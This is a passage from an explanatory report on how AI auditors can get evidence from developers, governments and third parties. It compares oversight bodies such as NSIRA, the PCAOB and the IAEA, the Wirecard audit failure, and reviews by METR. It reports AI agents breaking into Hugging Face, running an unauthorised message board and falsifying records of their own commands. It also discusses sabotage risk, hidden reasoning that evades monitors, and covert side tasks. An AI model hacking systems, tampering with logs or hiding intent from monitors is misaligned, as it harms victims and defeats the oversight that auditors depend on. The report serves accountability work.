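The GAO can sue for records outside intelligence, but it still often doesn't get what it asks for. It has almost never gone to court. In 2002 it sued for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, and a judge dismissed the case because the comptroller general lacked standing. Congress reaffirmed the power to sue in 2017. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026) reports that GAO leaders told staff in May of "significant access issues" and named five particularly uncooperative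 bodies, including the Commerce Department, which houses the government's civilian AI testers. For a study of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the GAO had to rely on court filings, official notices and press releases. The GAO's general counsel said the office still gets what it needs for most of its work but doesn't count how many audits run into refusals.

### Standing review bodies in Canada and Britain

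Canada's parliament gave its intelligence reviewers a stronger right of access. The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), set up in 2019, examines whether national security work anywhere in the federal government is lawful, reasonable and necessary. NSIRA's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes a right to all information that a reviewed department holds, including classified and legally privileged material. The only exception is Cabinet confidences, the records of ministers' private deliberations. When NSIRA investigates a complaint, its right applies "despite any other Act of Parliament", according to Justice Canada's *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Act* (2019).

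NSIRA also decides for itself which documents and explanations it needs from a department. The Illinois AI law doesn't settle who decides that.

The government appoints NSIRA's members for terms of up to five years, on the prime minister's recommendation and after consulting the opposition parties. Members and staff take an oath and must meet government security requirements. Ministers cannot edit NSIRA's findings.

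Even so, NSIRA has had trouble using its right. In internal records from 2021, it complained that the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which intercepts foreign communications, had a culture of "resisting and impeding" review. According to CKPG Today's *‘Systemic difficulties’ hampered review of Canada’s cyberspy service* (2023), a Canadian Press report, late replies were adding about three months to a typical review. NSIRA also wanted to search some of CSE's databases itself, because it could not otherwise verify what CSE's staff had chosen to give it.

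CSE replied that it had met every request, and one of its deputy chiefs attributed the friction to "growing pains". Both accounts could be true, because an agency can answer every question and still answer slowly, or leave out a file that the reviewer doesn't know exists. Parsons, in *Unpacking NSIRA's 2020 Annual Report*, distinguishes direct access from "proxy" access, where the agency's own people stand between the reviewer and the agency's systems. METR had the same problem at OpenAI, where it got a fuller set of transcripts only after noticing gaps. In March 2023 CSE began a trial that let NSIRA independently look at files for its reviews, and NSIRA reported that access had improved.

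In its report for 2024, NSIRA credits several departments with faster and fuller replies, but it still calls inconsistent disclosure "routine" and says that some institutions resist its access rights. NSIRA takes disputes to senior officials and then to the responsible minister, "with mixed results". This is weak arbitration, because the minister also answers for the department withholding the information.

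NSIRA's main sanction is to publish, with each review, a rating of how responsive each department was. In one recent review of how departments share security information, NSIRA found that all of them met its expectations for responsiveness. Parsons (2023), in *Highlights from NSIRA’s 2022 Annual Report*, suggests that NSIRA may be using such ratings to build a case for changing the law. The ratings take little work to produce, and a reader who sees a poor one knows to treat the findings with more caution.

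Publication also causes disputes. NSIRA says that departments demand overbroad or unsubstantiated redactions in every file it prepares for release under the access to information law. But the published reports can still be damaging. Lethbridge News Now's *Watchdog raps intelligence service over lack of reporting on possibly illegal acts* (May 2026) describes a review which found that Canada's domestic intelligence service had not fully informed its minister of potentially illegal conduct by employees. Reviewers probably could not have established that without access to the service's internal files.

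Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) has the narrower task of auditing the accounts of MI5, MI6 and the signals agency GCHQ. The Government Resources and Accounts Act 2000 gives the NAO's head, the comptroller and auditor general, a right to the documents behind government accounts. Vetted NAO staff carry out the audits. The public gets one short financial statement covering all three agencies, with the auditor's opinion attached, while the chair of Parliament's Public Accounts Committee can see the detailed accounts.

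If one of the agencies refused to give the NAO a file, the auditor could qualify its opinion on the accounts. Parliament would see the qualification even though the accounts are secret, which gives the agencies some reason to cooperate. But a clean opinion mainly establishes that the figures are fairly stated and that the money was spent as Parliament intended. It is not evidence that an operation was lawful or that a surveillance system works.

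The British failure most relevant to AI audits predates the 2000 Act. In 1987 the journalist Duncan Campbell revealed that the Ministry of Defence had kept a planned spy satellite called Zircon, expected to cost about £500 million, secret from the Public Accounts Committee. The committee did not know there was anything to ask for, so nobody had to refuse it a document. An AI auditor who doesn't know that a government tested a model likewise wouldn't know to ask for evidence from the test.

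### American inspectors and Chinese audit papers

The clearest case of a sanction giving inspectors access to secret files involves the PCAOB, the American regulator of auditors. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the PCAOB and accept inspections, wherever the firm is based. Inspectors read the firm's working papers, which record what its auditors checked and found.

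Audit firms in China could not give their audit papers to the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) without breaking Chinese law. State secrecy rules covered much of what the papers contained, and a securities law that took effect in 2020 forbids anyone in China to give securities documents to foreign regulators without the government's consent. More than 200 Chinese companies were selling shares to American investors, who relied on audits that the PCAOB could not check.

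Ordinary penalties achieved little. In 2012 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, brought a case against the Chinese affiliates of the big accounting networks for refusing to hand over papers on companies it suspected of fraud. Four settled in 2015 for $500,000 each. In 2013 the PCAOB signed a document-sharing agreement with Chinese regulators, but this also failed to give it the access it wanted.

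In 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, admitted that employees had invented about $300 million in sales. That December Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which requires the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB has been unable to inspect its auditor for three years in a row. The act moved the penalty from the audit firm to its clients, which a trading ban could ruin. This put pressure on the Chinese government, which wanted those clients to be able to raise money abroad.

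On 16 December 2021, the PCAOB formally determined that it could not completely inspect or investigate firms based in mainland China and Hong Kong, which it attributed to the position of the Chinese authorities. This determination started the countdown, and over the following months the SEC published the names of more than 100 companies at risk.

On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed an agreement with China's securities regulator and finance ministry that let it choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese side. Its inspectors could see complete, unredacted working papers, keep what they needed, and interview anyone who had worked on the audits. The exception was some sensitive information, such as personal data, which they could read but not take away.

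The PCAOB tested the agreement before accepting it. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn, examining eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen in mainland China and PwC in Hong Kong. On 15 December 2022 the board reversed its 2021 finding, but warned that it would issue a new one if China obstructed it again. Congress also shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two.

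In May 2023, the PCAOB published its inspectors' findings. All four of the KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four PwC Hong Kong audits had serious deficiencies, meaning the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board's chair called the results unacceptable, though the PCAOB also said that high deficiency rates are common in a country's first inspections. The findings don't show that the companies' accounts were false, and eight audits chosen partly for their risk can't establish a failure rate for Chinese auditing as a whole. But investors had relied on those opinions for years, and nobody outside China could have told them that most of the eight lacked proper support.

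The timing strongly suggests that the deal was largely due to the delisting threat, since years of negotiation and modest fines had failed and the deal came 20 months after the act. Chinese regulators also had their own reasons to settle, including a weak economy and a wish to keep foreign capital, but these would have mattered much less if the companies had not been about to lose their American listings.

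Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited costs and low trading volumes, but some observers suspected that Beijing did not want foreigners reading their audit files. If so, the threat opened ordinary files to inspectors but led the companies with the most sensitive files to leave the exchange, where it no longer applied to them. A rule that barred unaudited AI models from public sale could have a similar effect, because a developer could still supply its most secret systems to a defence ministry.

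### The atomic energy agency and intelligence on Iran

In the other cases, an auditor wants secrets from the body it is checking. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has also had to decide how far to trust secrets that other governments offered it about a country it was inspecting. An AI auditor who receives a classified warning about a model would face the same question.

Iran's safeguards agreement, in force since 1974, lets IAEA inspectors verify that Iran has not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Iran applied a protocol with wider inspection rights only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021. The agency can use intelligence from its member states but has no right to demand any. Its inspectors don't need a national security clearance from Iran, but Iran can reject individuals, and in 2023 it barred several of the most experienced. When Iran and the agency disagree, the IAEA's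 board of 35 member states decides whether Iran is complying. The board can refer the matter to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

In 2005 the United States began showing the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) documents, reportedly from a laptop smuggled out of Iran, that described work on high explosives and a missile warhead. Intelligence agencies had obvious motives to mislead, and in 2003 the IAEA had found that letters supposedly showing Iraq buying uranium from Niger were forged. One letter, dated 2000, carried the name of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989.

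The Iranian material had no such obvious flaw, so the agency tested it for consistency. Its November 2011 report describes more than a thousand pages of letters, reports, presentations, videos and engineering drawings. Analysts checked whether the technical content made sense and whether the people, organisations and dates matched across documents. They asked the states that supplied the material about their forensic work and sources. They then compared the material with information from more than ten countries, including procurement and travel records, and with satellite images, the agency's own inspections and Iran's statements. The agency concluded that the information was credible overall.

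Iran called the documents fabrications and objected that it had not received the originals. The objection had merit, because the states that supplied the intelligence would not let the agency hand over copies of much of it, and some existed only in electronic form. Iran therefore had to respond to material it could view but not examine forensically. It also pointed out that supposedly top-secret papers had no secrecy markings. Mohamed ElBaradei, who ran the agency until 2009, asked the states to let him share more.

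Consistency is weaker evidence than it looks, because a capable forger would also get the names and dates right, and the ten countries may have shared a source. But the agency's conclusion also has some support from outside the intelligence world. Iran itself accepted that some of the details about people and organisations were accurate, while denying that the work had anything to do with nuclear weapons.

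The IAEA did better when it could use a tip to find physical evidence. In 2018 Israel announced that it had seized an Iranian nuclear archive, and publicly named a warehouse in Turquzabad, Tehran. IAEA inspectors took samples there in early 2019 and found uranium particles that Iran had not declared, a result that others could accept without trusting Israel's documents.

In another case, the agency lost evidence because of delay. Early in 2012 it asked to visit a building at the Parchin military site, where it suspected that Iran had tested explosives, and Iran refused. Satellite images then showed workers altering buildings and moving soil. When Iran finally allowed sampling in 2015, Iranian staff took the samples while the agency watched on video. The agency reported that the earlier changes to the site had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there. In its final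 assessment that December, it judged that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003, but that the effort had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies.

Sanctions only help inspectors while the country being inspected would rather cooperate than bear the penalty. Despite years of UN sanctions, Iran kept inspectors out of its Parchin military site until little remained to find. In July 2025, after Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear sites, it suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency altogether.

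The public learns a good deal about these disputes. Reports to the IAEA's board are confidential at first, but most leak within hours or the board releases them. They list the requests Iran refused and what the agency could not conclude as a result. The identity of the states that supplied intelligence usually stays secret.

### What a private AI auditor lacks

| Inspector | Who settles a disputed request | What refusal can cost the holder |
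|---|---|---|
| GAO, for intelligence records | The agency that holds them | Criticism in Congress |
| NSIRA | Senior officials, then the minister | A poor public rating |
| NAO | The auditor decides what a gap does to the opinion | A qualified opinion before Parliament |
| PCAOB in China | The PCAOB decides whether its access was complete | A trading ban on the audit firm's clients |
| IAEA in Iran | The agency's board, then the Security Council | International sanctions |
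| Private AI auditor | Usually the developer | Usually the auditor's withdrawal or an unfavourable report |

These are only a handful of cases, and only China's allows a clear before-and-after comparison. But they do show that giving a few AI auditors security clearances would not solve the problem. A private auditor would also struggle to get a clearance, because an American company can't apply for one on its own and needs a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it for specific work. If the NSA holds the test results, it may also have to agree that the auditor needs to read them, and the GAO's experience shows that an intelligence agency can be reluctant to share information with people it regards as overseers.

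When the developer holds the evidence, a contract can supply some of what the auditor lacks. An AI audit contract could copy the PCAOB's terms almost word for word, letting the auditor choose which models and decisions to examine, read unredacted files and interview whoever did the work. Those terms go well beyond OpenAI's present agreements, under which OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may question. The contract could also name an arbitrator both sides accept and set a short deadline for a ruling, so that the developer couldn't wait for a log to expire. The auditor could begin, as NSIRA does, by sending the people in charge a letter that sets out what it is entitled to see.

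A severe sanction is harder to write into a contract, because a developer is unlikely to agree to it. Congress had to impose the delisting rule on companies. The nearest equivalent for AI would be for a law or a large customer to make an adequate audit a condition of sale, with someone other than the developer deciding whether the auditor had seen enough evidence.

None of this gives auditors access to evidence that a government holds, because neither the developer nor a state legislature can authorize disclosure of the NSA's secrets. Congress could let GAO staff with the right clearances read the classified test results and tell an auditor whether the results support the developer's claim. But it would first have to overrule the intelligence agencies on what the GAO may see, which Congress declined to do in 2010.

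## How can an auditor get evidence from companies outside the audit?

Cloud providers and testing firms may refuse to answer an auditor's questions because they have signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer, fear a lawsuit, or see no reason to spend time on somebody else's audit. Secrecy laws seldom stop them from answering. An auditor can write to these companies directly, read another auditor's report on them, or use inspection rights in their contracts with the developer.

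| Outside company | What its records could prove or disprove | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud host | Whether the developer rented enough computing power for an undisclosed training run | What the developer used it for, and what it rented elsewhere |
| Data supplier | Whether it sold the developer material, such as virology protocols, that the developer says it never bought | Whether the developer trained a model on it |
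| Testing contractor | Which version it tested, what it found, and whether the developer quotes it fairly | Whether the developer released that same version |
| Business customer | Whether the safeguards were on in its own deployment | What happened at other customers |
| Company harmed in an incident | What reached its servers and what left them | Why the model acted as it did |

A cloud host can only confirm what it billed the developer itself. To support a claim that there were no undisclosed training runs, the auditor needs an answer from every host the developer used, and a developer hiding a run would leave the host that ran it off the list it gives the auditor. The auditor can check the developer's outgoing payments for hosts missing from the list, much as financial auditors search later payments for debts that a company left out of its accounts.

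### Writing to the outsider directly

Financial auditors call a direct written reply from an outside party a confirmation, and ISA 505 sets the rules for it. The edition from Australia's auditing standards board (AUASB), which conforms with the international one, requires the auditor to control the whole exchange. Suppose a developer claims to have used 40 million chip-hours in the first half of the year, and the auditor wants its cloud host to confirm the figure.

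1. The auditor decides what to ask and whom. The host's billing department should know the figure, while the salesperson who looks after the developer may not, and has a reason to please the client.
2. The auditor checks the address independently, for example by ringing the host's switchboard instead of trusting an email address from the developer.
3. The auditor sends the request and has the reply come straight back, without passing through the developer.
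4. If no reply comes within a reasonable time, the auditor checks the address again and sends a reminder.

The request can state the figure and ask the host to agree, or leave a blank for the host to fill in. A blank stops the host from signing without looking anything up. But AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material* warns that blank requests may get fewer replies, because they take more effort to answer. For an important claim about training runs, a blank seems worth the risk of getting no reply.

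The developer can still obstruct these requests, because the host will probably want the developer's permission before it discusses the account. *External confirmations in an ISA audit*, from the English accountants' institute ICAEW, accepts that managers may have a good reason to forbid a request, such as a sensitive legal dispute that it could affect. They may also be trying to hide fraud. The auditor has to ask for the reason, look for evidence that it is genuine, reconsider the risk of fraud and find another way to test the claim that the request was meant to check. If the reason is not valid, or the other tests don't supply the evidence needed, the auditor tells the board and then decides how the missing evidence affects the audit's conclusion.

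For example, a developer might forbid its auditor from contacting a company that the developer's AI agents had hacked, because the two companies are negotiating compensation. The auditor could ask the lawyers for proof of the talks, then propose asking the company only for dates and server addresses.

Taxmann's *Audit procedures for external confirmations*, which covers India's version of the standard, distinguishes an outsider who doesn't reply from managers who block the request. When an outsider doesn't reply, the auditor goes on to alternative procedures, such as comparing the host's invoices with the developer's payments. Under ISA 505, though, the auditor sometimes needs a reply, and more invoices from the developer can't replace it. This can happen when the facts exist only outside the company, or when the auditor no longer trusts the company's own records.

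Auditors can also send a "negative" request, which asks the outside company to reply only if it disagrees with the information in the letter. Silence is much weaker evidence than a reply, because the auditor can't tell whether the company agreed or never opened the letter.

Banks routinely answer auditors' confirmation letters, but AI auditing is so new that a cloud host is unlikely to have anyone assigned to answer them. So an auditor should probably arrange for a reply before the audit starts.

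### Reading a report by the supplier's own auditor

Large suppliers can't let in an auditor from every customer, so many hire one auditor to examine their controls and then give the report to all their customers. SOC 2 is a common report of this kind for technology companies and uses criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It always covers security, and the supplier can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report assesses whether the controls were well designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months.

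ISA 402 governs how financial auditors use reports by a supplier's auditor. It covers services that affect a client's accounts, so an AI auditor with a SOC 2 report could follow its method but wouldn't be formally applying the standard. The auditor must be satisfied that the supplier's auditor is competent and independent, that the report covers the right period, and that the tests are relevant to the claim. The report's conclusions may also depend on customers doing certain things themselves, such as closing the accounts of staff who leave. The auditor has to check that the developer does these things, because the supplier's auditor didn't.

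Subcontractors are the biggest pitfall. Suppose a developer claims that its model's weights would be hard to steal, and stores them with a hosting company that rents space in another company's data centre. The hosting company's report can treat the data centre in two ways.

Under the inclusive method, the report also covers the data centre's controls. The hosting company's auditor tests the locks, guards and visitor records, and the data centre must cooperate and sign its own statement about these controls.

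Under the carve-out method, the audit does not cover the data centre's controls. The report describes what the data centre does and lists the controls that the hosting company assumes the data centre has. The auditor tests only how the hosting company monitors this subcontractor, so the report can be completely clean even though nobody has tested the data centre's controls.

The carve-out method is easier to arrange, because a small supplier can hardly make a large cloud company take part in its audit. The report identifies what it omits, but a developer that announces "our host has a clean SOC 2 report" may not mention the omission. If the omitted service matters to the claim, ISA 402 requires the auditor to get evidence about the subcontractor, perhaps from the subcontractor's own audit report.

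Even an inclusive report covers only controls. A host's SOC 2 report is useful evidence about the security of weights, but it doesn't show how many chips one customer used. A testing firm's SOC 2 report might show that the firm protects its clients' secrets well, but not whether its tests are any good.

### Using an audit clause in the supplier's contract

A developer can write a right of inspection into its contract with a supplier. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, already requires banks and insurers to include access and audit rights in contracts for technology services that support critical functions. These rights extend to an outside auditor appointed by the bank. Cloud companies that want banks as customers have had to accept such terms, so it would be hard for them to argue that inspection is impossible. Without such a law, a small AI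 developer would have less power to get these terms, but the largest developers are among the cloud companies' most valuable customers.

If the clause lets only the developer use the right, the auditor depends on the developer to exercise it. A better clause would let the auditor act directly and would release the supplier from its duty of confidentiality when dealing with that auditor. It would also cover subcontractors, set how long the supplier must keep its logs, and stay in force after the contract ends.

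A contract clause can help an auditor get evidence from hosts, data suppliers and testing contractors, and a developer could put a similar clause in its terms for business customers. A clause may not help with a company that the developer's model has harmed, because that company may have no contract with the developer.

### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard was a payments company in Germany's leading share index. On 22 June 2020, it announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold in escrow accounts was missing, according to the *Fast track peer review report* by ESMA, the EU's securities regulator. The money had supposedly come from business with partner companies, which processed card payments in countries where Wirecard had no licence. A trustee was supposed to be holding it at OCBC, a bank in Singapore.

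Wirecard's auditor, EY, could have asked the bank OCBC directly whether the escrow accounts existed. Between 2016 and 2018 it instead relied on screenshots and documents from Wirecard and the trustee, according to Financial Times reporting summarised by Fortune (2020). OCBC later said that neither Wirecard nor the trustee had ever had an escrow account there.

An EY auditor testified that the firm had gone years without asking for bank statements for these accounts. Accounting Today's *Wirecard ‘criminals’ duped us, says EY auditor* reports his view that relying on the trustees complied with auditing rules. The Irish Times' *EY failed to ask for Wirecard bank statements for three years* quotes the head of audit at a rival firm as saying that only a very poor audit could have gone without confirmations from the bank. The rival auditor seems to have the better argument. The trustee's letters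 counted as external evidence, but Wirecard had hired the trustee, and the money was supposed to be at a bank.

EY also had a warning, described in The Irish Times' *EY came close to uncovering Wirecard fraud in 2016* (2023). The trustee gave an answer that didn't match the €150 million in Wirecard's books. Wirecard's head of accounting told EY that the answer covered only "direct cash" and that a second confirmation would surely follow. The trustee confirmed the €150 million the same day, in an email to Wirecard. Under ISA 505, a reply that reaches the auditor through the client is a reason to doubt it.

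Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard manager, has told a Munich court that in later years he faked bank statements and balance confirmations in the trustee's name. In a separate case, the same court declared Wirecard's 2017 and 2018 accounts void because the company had materially overstated its assets. According to BTW Media, the court did not need to decide in that case whether particular bank confirmations were forged.

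KPMG had tried to check the money before the collapse. Wirecard's supervisory board hired it in October 2019, after press articles had questioned the partner business. KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020), dated 27 April, concluded that it could state neither that the partner revenues of 2016 to 2018 existed nor that they didn't. It blamed Wirecard's internal organisation and, above all, the partners' unwillingness to take part fully. The main gaps were these:

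- KPMG received no bank statements or bank confirmations for the trust accounts in those years. The trustee had ended the relationship in late 2019 and, KPMG heard, no longer answered.
- About €1 billion of payments into those accounts therefore had only the trustee's letters behind them. By contrast, KPMG could trace €85 million that partners had paid into accounts at Wirecard's own bank.
- The partners did not supply the card transaction data or their contracts with merchants, so KPMG could not check whether the underlying sales had taken place.
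- Nearly all the documents were electronic copies, and KPMG could not verify that they were authentic.

The evidence KPMG did get was more consistent than reliable. The balances the trustee confirmed matched Wirecard's books exactly, but Wirecard's accountants had entered whatever total the trustee confirmed each quarter, so an invented total would also have matched. KPMG also compared more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019 with the partners' statements, and the volumes differed by at most 0.017%. But the transaction records came from Wirecard's own platform, and KPMG had not yet traced the payments or asked the merchants. KPMG called the result interim and refused to apply it to earlier years.

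By then a new trustee had supposedly moved the money to two banks in the Philippines. A branch employee told KPMG's staff in March 2020 that one of the banks held balances for Wirecard, and EY passed on scans of letters from both banks. KPMG wanted letters sent directly to it by the bank departments that handle such enquiries, but it had not received them when it reported, a delay blamed on the coronavirus. EY got a reliable answer in June, when it reached senior managers who could speak for the banks and they admitted that the earlier certificates were "spurious".

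Wirecard exploited the uncertainty in the meantime. Wirecard's *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) announced that KPMG had identified no incriminating evidence of balance sheet forgery. Five days later, Wirecard's *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020) went further, claiming that the partner revenues "have been verified" to the standard of an annual audit. The company said the missing data was "primarily in the control of third parties", according to Accounting Today's *Wirecard says KPMG could not review all data for audit*. An AI developer whose cloud host ignored the auditor's letters could similarly announce, truthfully, that the auditor had found no sign of an undisclosed training run.

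Wirecard's contracts didn't help KPMG much either. From 2018 Wirecard was entitled to one partner's annual accounts, but it gave KPMG none, and KPMG had to find the partner's 2017 accounts in public sources. KPMG also found contractual rights that Wirecard could not show it had ever used. An audit clause is of little use if only the audited company can invoke it and that company has something to hide.

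KPMG received no evidence that anyone had assessed the trustee's reliability during those years. A controls report on the trustee might have provided better evidence, because another auditor would have had to examine the trustee. But a carve-out report that omitted the bank could still have been clean, since the trustee might have kept orderly records of an account that did not exist.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face incident

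When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the evidence was spread across several companies. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, which recorded their actions and reasoning. Hugging Face had its own server records. The agents had also used a machine that another company rented from the cloud provider Modal, so that company and Modal may also have held records.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated from OpenAI's side. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how much their view changed over six days on site.

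| Days at OpenAI | Transcripts they had | Share of the relevant activity |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Unknown at the time |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | Roughly 30%, on OpenAI's later count |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

The auditors also had about 1.2 million entries from an unauthorised message board that the agents had set up, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. To test whether the transcripts were complete, they took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. In the final set of transcripts, they found the exact action for 93 messages and the likely author of six more. Other auditors could use this method wherever two sets of records describe the same events. The test would be stronger if the two sets came from different companies, because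 here OpenAI supplied both.

The three investigators had far too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which the investigators spot-checked but often had to trust. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about.

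A more awkward problem was that Sol had taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They noticed no specific lie, but weren't confident that they would have caught one. An auditor in this position would do better to use a model from another company. OpenAI would probably object to sending its raw transcripts to a competitor, but running an openly available model on OpenAI's premises might avoid that objection.

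Wijk and colleagues report other limits. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they had no access to the unreleased model that made up most of the attackers. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered. The assignment did not cover the extent of the security breach or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

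The inquiry apparently did not use Hugging Face's underlying records. Both of its main sources came from OpenAI, and it relied on both companies' timelines for some technical details of the attack. The transcripts supported Hugging Face's account that it had cut the agents off on 13 July.

Hugging Face's server logs could have helped the investigators check OpenAI's transcripts for falsification. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had falsified part of the record of their own commands. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but they might have missed subtler cases. Altering OpenAI's transcript doesn't change what Hugging Face's server received, so an auditor with both records could look for mismatches. The comparison would be imperfect because the agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems and might have tampered with logs there too, and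 because the investigators had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. In tests, their estimates were typically off by about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

Hugging Face's records could also help show what the agents took, which matters to anyone whose data was on the platform. An auditor would have had to ask for the records as a favour, perhaps while Hugging Face was deciding whether to make a claim against OpenAI.

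### The incidents involving Irregular

Testing contractors can scatter the evidence further. The trade publication ITPro attributed 2026 incidents involving three developers to misconfigurations by one contractor, Irregular. An auditor working with just one of the developers would see only that developer's transcripts and correspondence with Irregular, and could easily mistake a recurring fault for an isolated error.

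Irregular's own settings for the tests would be the best evidence of whether one mistake caused all three incidents, but its agreements with the other two clients may well forbid it to share them. The auditor could instead ask Irregular to confirm in writing when it first used the faulty setting, how many clients were affected, and when it corrected the setting. Irregular could answer those questions without identifying anyone. If it refused, the auditor would have to rely on the developer's copy of the test set-up, which might be enough to explain that developer's incident but not to establish whether Irregular had fixed the cause.

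## How much can interviews establish when records are withheld?

An auditor who can't get the records can usually still interview the people who were there and learn which records exist and who has them. But most safety claims amount to claims that nothing went wrong, and under ISA 500, as reproduced by TaxGuru, interviews alone ("inquiry") do not ordinarily show that.

*ISA 330*, the standard on how auditors respond to risk, requires auditors who test a control to combine inquiry with other procedures. So if a head of security says that two people must approve every copy of a model's weights, the auditor should also look at some approvals, or watch what happens when one person tries to make a copy alone.

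### Why an honest answer can be wrong

Suppose an auditor asks a safety team's manager in October whether anyone on the team objected to a release at a meeting in March, and she says no one did. She may have forgotten a colleague's doubt, especially if the release then went well. She also has reasons to remember the meeting as calm, because she approved the release and owns shares in the company. She may have missed the meeting and be repeating what her deputy told her. The auditor may be talking to her only because the company suggested her, and the engineer who objected may have left in June.

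Hearsay can mislead an auditor even when nobody lies. It is probably most common with government tests, because so few people see the results. The NNSA gave Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, so an Anthropic executive who told an auditor that the government was comfortable with a model would be summarising results that Anthropic had seen only in summary.

ICPAK's *Audit Evidence*, a manual from Kenya's accountancy institute, treats evidence from inside an organisation as more reliable if it comes from a reliable senior official, from several different people, or from an employee with no financial interest in the organisation. An auditor would struggle to find an employee with no financial interest at a frontier AI company, where many hold equity. Senior officials know why the company took a decision but may never have seen the test logs behind it.

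Intentions are a special case, because there may be no record of them to withhold. ISA 500 suggests looking at whether managers have carried out stated intentions before, what reasons they give and whether they can do what they say. If a developer says it would halt a training run that crossed a danger threshold, the auditor can ask what happened the last time a run came close, and whether anyone on duty at night has the authority to stop one.

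### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

In 2025 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) documents the use of staff questioning better than any other AI review so far, because it includes an appendix on how METR checked the argument.

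Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft critique by the company's own stress-testing team, sample data from its alignment tests, and the internal evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 had not crossed one of the company's danger thresholds. METR sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, and then asked for more detail on five subjects.

| What METR asked about | What Anthropic provided |
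|---|---|
| How it had checked that its monitors were accurate | Evidence, which METR did not publish |
| A "deceptive AI" persona that had appeared in early versions of the model | Evidence, which METR did not publish |
| How much more effective computing power went into the newer model | Estimates and some of the method; METR could not verify the figures directly |
| How far training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning | A correction of its own earlier answer |
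| Whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the documents it relied on | A statement that it had received no reports of non-compliance with its safety policy concerning sabotage |

Anthropic answered some of these questions in writing and others on calls, but METR didn't publish which answers were in writing.

Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read that text for signs of bad intent. If training punishes a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to leave them out of the text without giving them up. Anthropic first told METR that there had been a negligible amount of such pressure. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The first answer seems to have resulted from a miscommunication inside the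 company. The corrected answer supported one of METR's main disagreements with the report, that Opus 4 might have misaligned goals and never write about them.

METR asked for specifics that Anthropic's staff had to go back and check, so nobody at METR had to judge whether anyone sounded honest. Anthropic was cooperative and its first answer was sincere, but the answer was wrong, and an auditor who had accepted it would have repeated the mistake.

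The part of the review closest to a conventional audit interview was much smaller. METR wanted to question employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, to check whether the accounts matched. Anthropic posted an open call in Slack for volunteers who knew the subject, and allowed METR to contact them and other employees privately for one-to-one interviews. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is mildly reassuring, but only about the matters that employee knew about.

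METR acknowledged that it had to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game the review. The clearest example is the estimates of computing power, which METR used to judge whether Opus 4 was dramatically more capable than its predecessor. METR counted these estimates among the only redactions material to its assessment, so readers had to rely on METR for figures that it had itself taken on trust from Anthropic. The statement about whistleblowers also depended on Anthropic's word, and even if it was accurate, a lack of complaints may only mean that people kept quiet.

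METR again relied on questions for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic answered more than two dozen, and METR dropped or downgraded some of its objections as a result. In one answer, Anthropic disclosed that its tests of whether the model could secretly carry out suspicious side tasks had methodological problems, and that the model's true score was probably lower than the published one. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected faults in Anthropic's other experiments. Auditors should treat any such admission as evidence about how carefully the company did the rest of its work.

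Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on what Opus 4.6 could do on its own was a small survey of its employees. METR did not think the survey would reliably catch worrying new abilities. Employees can describe what they have seen a model do, but they may not know what it could do if someone tried harder to draw out its abilities.

### Can an auditor tell when someone is lying?

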